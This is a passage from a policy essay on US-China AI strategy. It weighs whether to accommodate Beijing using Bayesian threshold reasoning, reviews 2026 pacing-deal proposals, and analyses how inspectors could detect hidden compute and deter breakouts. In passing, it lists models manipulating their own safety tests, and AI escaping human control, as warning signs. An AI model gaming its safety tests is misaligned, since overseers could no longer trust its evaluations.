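which is the same as

q < S / (S + L)

If L is three times S, the United States should accommodate China only if the chance that China is expansionist is below 25 percent. An official who began with even odds would then need evidence more than three times as likely to come from a security seeker as from an expansionist. China's acceptance of inspectors would be strong enough evidence, since it would lower the official's estimate to 17 percent. Joining a dialogue would leave the estimate at 50 percent, because an expansionist is as likely to join as a security seeker.

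The threshold also depends on the step. These examples assume an official who puts the chance of expansionism at 30 percent.

| Step | L compared with S | Accommodate if the chance is below | Decision at 30 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing research on AI safety | One-tenth | 91 percent | Accommodate |
| A pacing deal with good inspections | Equal | 50 percent | Accommodate |
| Selling advanced chips | 3 times | 25 percent | Refuse |
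| Accepting parity when a short lead could be decisive | 9 times | 10 percent | Refuse |

The values of L are only illustrative, and much of the argument about China is really about what they should be. Rhodium Group says the main disagreement is over AI that builds its successors without human help. Anthropic and many of those who favour strict controls think such AI could give the leader a decisive advantage, which would make a mistaken concession ruinous. Jensen Huang and others who favour sales think it would be another ordinary step in AI's development. Two officials who both put the chance of expansionism at 30 percent could therefore disagree about selling the H200 because they disagree about AI.

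Estimates of China's strength also affect L. *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* (Vagle 2026) argues that people who expect an American slowdown to let China win misread Beijing's capabilities. The title refers to the late 1950s, when many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. If China is further behind than those who fear a slowdown think, the United States loses less by slowing down for a while, even if China is expansionist.

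The danger from AI itself mainly raises S. If a hostile race makes both countries careless with a technology that could escape their control, confronting a security seeker is a very harmful mistake. Amodei believes that AI is both decisive and dangerous, so for him L and S are both large. The formula then gives no simple answer, which helps explain why he looks for a slowdown that China cannot exploit.

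### Steps designed to reveal intentions

Washington can also test China's intentions before it decides, but a test is useful only if its result could change the decision. Suppose the chance that China is expansionist is 40 percent and L is three times S. Without more evidence, the United States should refuse to accommodate China, at an expected loss of 0.6S. It could first offer mutual inspections. On the figures in the table of observations, China would accept about one time in five, and the chance that it is expansionist would then be 12 percent, low enough to justify accommodation. If China refused, the chance would rise to 47 percent, and Washington should still not accommodate it. The option of making the offer first lowers the expected loss to 0.49S, so the offer is worth making if any harm it does is less than about 0.11S.

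In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a method for making such offers during the Cold War and called it graduated reciprocation. A state announces a small conciliatory step, invites its rival to respond with one of its own, and carries out the step on schedule without waiting for the rival to agree. The step should be easy to verify and should leave the state able to defend itself. If the rival responds in kind, the state takes a larger step. If the rival takes advantage, the state responds just firmly enough to cancel the gain, then tries again.

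President Kennedy did something similar in June 1963, when he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Less than two months later, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned all nuclear tests except those underground. The three had been negotiating for years, so Kennedy's announcement was only part of the reason they agreed. Kennedy also gave up little, because American scientists had finished a large series of tests the year before. The Soviet Union kept the treaty but went on building missiles, so its reciprocation on testing, though real, revealed little about what it wanted elsewhere.

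Kydd's work on trust identifies a difficulty with Osgood's small steps. Their size makes them safe to take, but it also lets an expansionist state match them with little sacrifice. Repeating them helps less than it seems to. Suppose China's response to one small step is 1.25 times as likely from a security seeker as from an expansionist. Three such responses would have a combined ratio of nearly 2 if they were independent. But an expansionist China that had decided to look peaceful would match all three, so the second and third would add almost nothing to the first. Later steps therefore have to be ones that an aggressor would give up more to match.

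The two governments could begin by exchanging detailed reports of AI accidents, including which model was involved and what went wrong. Each could then admit the other's inspectors to one data centre, and later limit its largest training runs for six months while inspectors watched. Finally, each might let inspectors count the chips leaving its factories. Either government could stop at any stage, having lost some secrets and time.

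Chip sales fail this test. The Busan truce comes closer to passing, since either side could reverse it, but it is also weak evidence because any Chinese government would have wanted relief from American tariffs.

### The 2026 proposals as tests

The Center for American Progress made one of the least demanding proposals, suggesting five results for the September dialogue: a "red phone" for urgent safety concerns, a shared definition of a genuine security threat from AI, a working group on pacing, a joint commitment to publish research on keeping AI under control, and a statement from the two presidents. The summit that month produced a channel much like the red phone.

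An expansionist China could agree to almost everything on the list without giving up much, so China's agreement would be weak evidence about its aims. But the United States would also lose little if it had misjudged China. The center notes that the United States might want to publish some safety methods even if China published none, because Chinese developers could use them to make their models safer. By the threshold test, this is worth doing even if China is probably expansionist.

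A stronger test would use a condition that the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV set before the talks. In a post, it said that the United States must first prove that any rules were equally effective against American companies, and it asked for third-party audits of those companies. The center notes that the United States has already met much of this condition, and that an Illinois law will require independent audits of leading AI models from January 2028. American negotiators could ask for the same audits of Chinese companies. A government that was using safety talks only to slow the Americans down would find such audits harder to accept than a hotline.

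The center's main argument is that Beijing could cooperate without trusting Washington, because an AI that nobody controlled could cause chaos and threaten the Communist Party's rule. This is a good reason to expect cooperation, but it applies equally to an expansionist Party and a frightened one. Since either would have reason to sign a deal, signing one would be weak evidence of the Party's aims. A pacing deal could therefore be worth having without settling the dispute about China.

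Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, also designs a pact for governments that distrust each other. She once chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, the international body that sets rules against money laundering. She proposes that the two countries agree on warning signs and on what each would slow or pause when they appeared, instead of negotiating a general limit on the pace of AI development. The signs might include AI doing much more AI research on its own, models manipulating their own safety tests, and sudden increases in a developer's compute. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and wants cheating to be risky enough that compliance makes sense.

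Under such a pact, China would have to give up little until a warning sign appeared. Useful evidence would come only when one side had to slow down, which is also when a mistake about China would be most dangerous. American companies are ahead, so they would probably meet the warning signs first, and Washington would have to slow down before it learned whether Beijing would. The pact would be a better test if China had to accept monitoring of its compute from the start.

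Salib and his co-author Simon Goldstein would threaten to throttle China's AI development to get a deal, but that threat would make China's acceptance weaker evidence that it seeks security. Suppose that without pressure a security seeker would accept half the time and an expansionist state 20 percent of the time. The security seeker would then be 2.5 times as likely to accept. If the threat raised those chances to 80 and 60 percent, it would be only 1.3 times as likely to accept, because even an expansionist state would want relief. Refusal would become stronger evidence of expansionism, since an expansionist state would be twice as likely as a security seeker to refuse, up from 1.6 times. This assumes that a frightened China would give way under pressure. On the spiral model it might resist instead, and Washington would mistake its fear for ambition.

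MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want the talks to remain a modest exchange of technical practices, with negotiation and export controls excluded. The two governments' 2024 meeting in Geneva is a precedent for their caution. The Americans wanted to discuss misuse of AI and the Chinese concentrated on export controls, according to News Times' *Will Trump and Xi try to slow the AI arms race* (2026). Officials had described that meeting as the first of several, but no others followed. Technical exchanges might avoid that outcome, but they would reveal very little about what Beijing would give up.

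Many specialists doubted that this would achieve much. In Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues' *AI Safety* (2026), a set of forecasts from the Center for European Policy Analysis, Kevin Allison expected at best a working group, a hotline or a framework for later talks, because Beijing's overriding concern is to protect the Party. The September summit produced something close to that. James Lewis said that few of China's past commitments had produced results, and that Xi wanted concessions at minimal cost. Elly Rostoum added that a deal from the mid-2010s to stop the two countries hacking each other had largely disappeared. This record is a good reason not to rely on promises that nobody can enforce. It is weaker evidence about China's aims, since a security-seeking China would also stop complying if it believed the Americans were still hacking. Their colleague Emily Otto was more hopeful, because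 neither country wants to lose control of AI that improves itself.

*What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, Carnegie Endowment, 2026) points out that American companies have not agreed whether a slower pace would mean limits on what models can do, on compute, or on how developers divide their resources. Until they agree, a pacing deal could not test China, because nobody could tell whether China had broken it. Singer thinks Beijing's hostility to slowing down probably reflects current relations and may change once Chinese companies see serious dangers in their own models. If such dangers appeared and Beijing still refused every form of restraint, the restrainers would have to explain why.

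The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) is less dismissive than that sounds, because it also warns against ruling the two leaders out.

### What inspectors could find today

A limit on AI would provide evidence about China only if someone could check whether China was complying. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide this checking into monitoring a country's declared chips, tracking new chips from the factory, and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as dangerous AI requires less compute.

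Tracking new chips should be fairly easy outside China. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and ASML alone makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. The main gap in tracking is Huawei's output, and closing it would require inspectors in Chinese factories.

Existing chips are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite work by Epoch AI, which had identified the data centres for only 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. It had traced 15.7 million to an owner and attributed another 1.12 million to China. Epoch searched public sources for large sites, so an intelligence agency should do better.

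The chance of finding a hidden data centre depends mostly on how much power it uses. Satellites can reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts, but a cheat could spread a training run over many smaller sites. In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) used American data to work out whether monitoring the electricity grid would reveal these smaller sites.

| Hidden site | Power it would use | How inspectors might find it |
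|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s in their own building | About 10 megawatts | Satellites can see the cooling equipment |
| 20,000 H100s inside a large factory | About 32 megawatts | Only about fifty American industrial sites use enough power to hide it, so inspectors could visit them all |
| 16 H100s on their own electricity meter | About 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 homes | Heavy use day and night is rare in a commercial building |
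| 16 H100s behind a larger building's meter | About 26 kilowatts | The grid data would not reveal it directly, so inspectors would have to search likely buildings |

For many versions of the last case, Parshall estimates that the United States would need about as many inspections as its workplace safety agency already carries out, roughly 30,000 a year. Hidden loads have also been found before. BC Hydro, the power company in British Columbia, compared readings from different parts of its grid to find cannabis growers who were stealing electricity, and cut the thefts by more than 80 percent. Many of the growers were using about as much power as 16 H100s.

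BC Hydro wanted to catch the growers, but a Chinese government that was cheating would control the meters, and could falsify the readings or keep inspectors away. Parshall's method is better suited to helping an honest government police its own companies. To catch a cheating government, Washington would need sources that Beijing did not control. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates spies, leaks and whistleblowers as highly feasible within a year. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have the United States and China each run an independent verification effort, with full access to declarations and inspection results. It would also encourage insiders to report violations, because satellites and other national intelligence would not catch every dangerous one.

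If China cheated, a project small enough to hide should also advance much more slowly than its open programme. The 20,000 H100s in the table could complete a very large training run in about two years, but that is less than 2 percent of the number of chips Epoch attributed to China. The slower pace would offer less protection if developers learned to build dangerous AI with far less compute.

### If the answer comes too late

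Evidence about China's intentions may arrive too late to inform the decision. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) calculates how long a country would have to respond if its rival secretly broke a pause in AI development. In his example, China is six months behind the United States but would need 12 months to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress comes from copying the leader and it has less to copy as it gets closer.

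But both countries' compute keeps growing during the pause, so a country that starts cheating later catches up faster. Catching up takes 8.6 months if the cheating starts one year into the pause and 5.7 months if it starts two years in. Inspectors who needed ten months to discover the cheating would catch it in time if it began at the start of the pause, but not if it began a year later.

Inspectors can deter cheating without catching most of it. In Gan's example, keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country, an undetected breakout 3.2, and an open race 1. If d is the chance that inspectors catch a cheat in time, cheating does not pay when

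d × 1 + (1 − d) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5

which requires d to be at least 32 percent. A more ambitious China would need closer watching. If it valued an undetected breakout at 4, inspectors would need a 50 percent chance of catching it. Both figures concern deterrence only. A China that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time in the first case and half the time in the second, which an objector could reasonably call too often.

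As the time to respond shrinks, inspectors have to work faster, and eventually monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. In Gan's example, this happens after 18.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last 31.8 months, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement could not begin. Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, and he assumes that overtaking a paused rival is valuable in itself. In his example, the United States would still reach the most advanced level of AI first after restarting, so a breakout might matter less than these figures suggest.

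The reasoning favours short agreements over long ones. The two countries could sign a one-year pause and renew it only if inspectors had become fast enough for the following year. They would also have to agree beforehand on when development could resume, or each would see the other's restart as an attempt to break out of the agreement. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests starting with a survey of American and Chinese experts on what the dangers are and which methods would address them.

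Selling chips to China would leave less time to respond. Gan calculates that if China had as much compute as the United States but were still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. A restrainer who wants a pacing deal therefore has good reason to oppose large chip sales, even if China is a security seeker.
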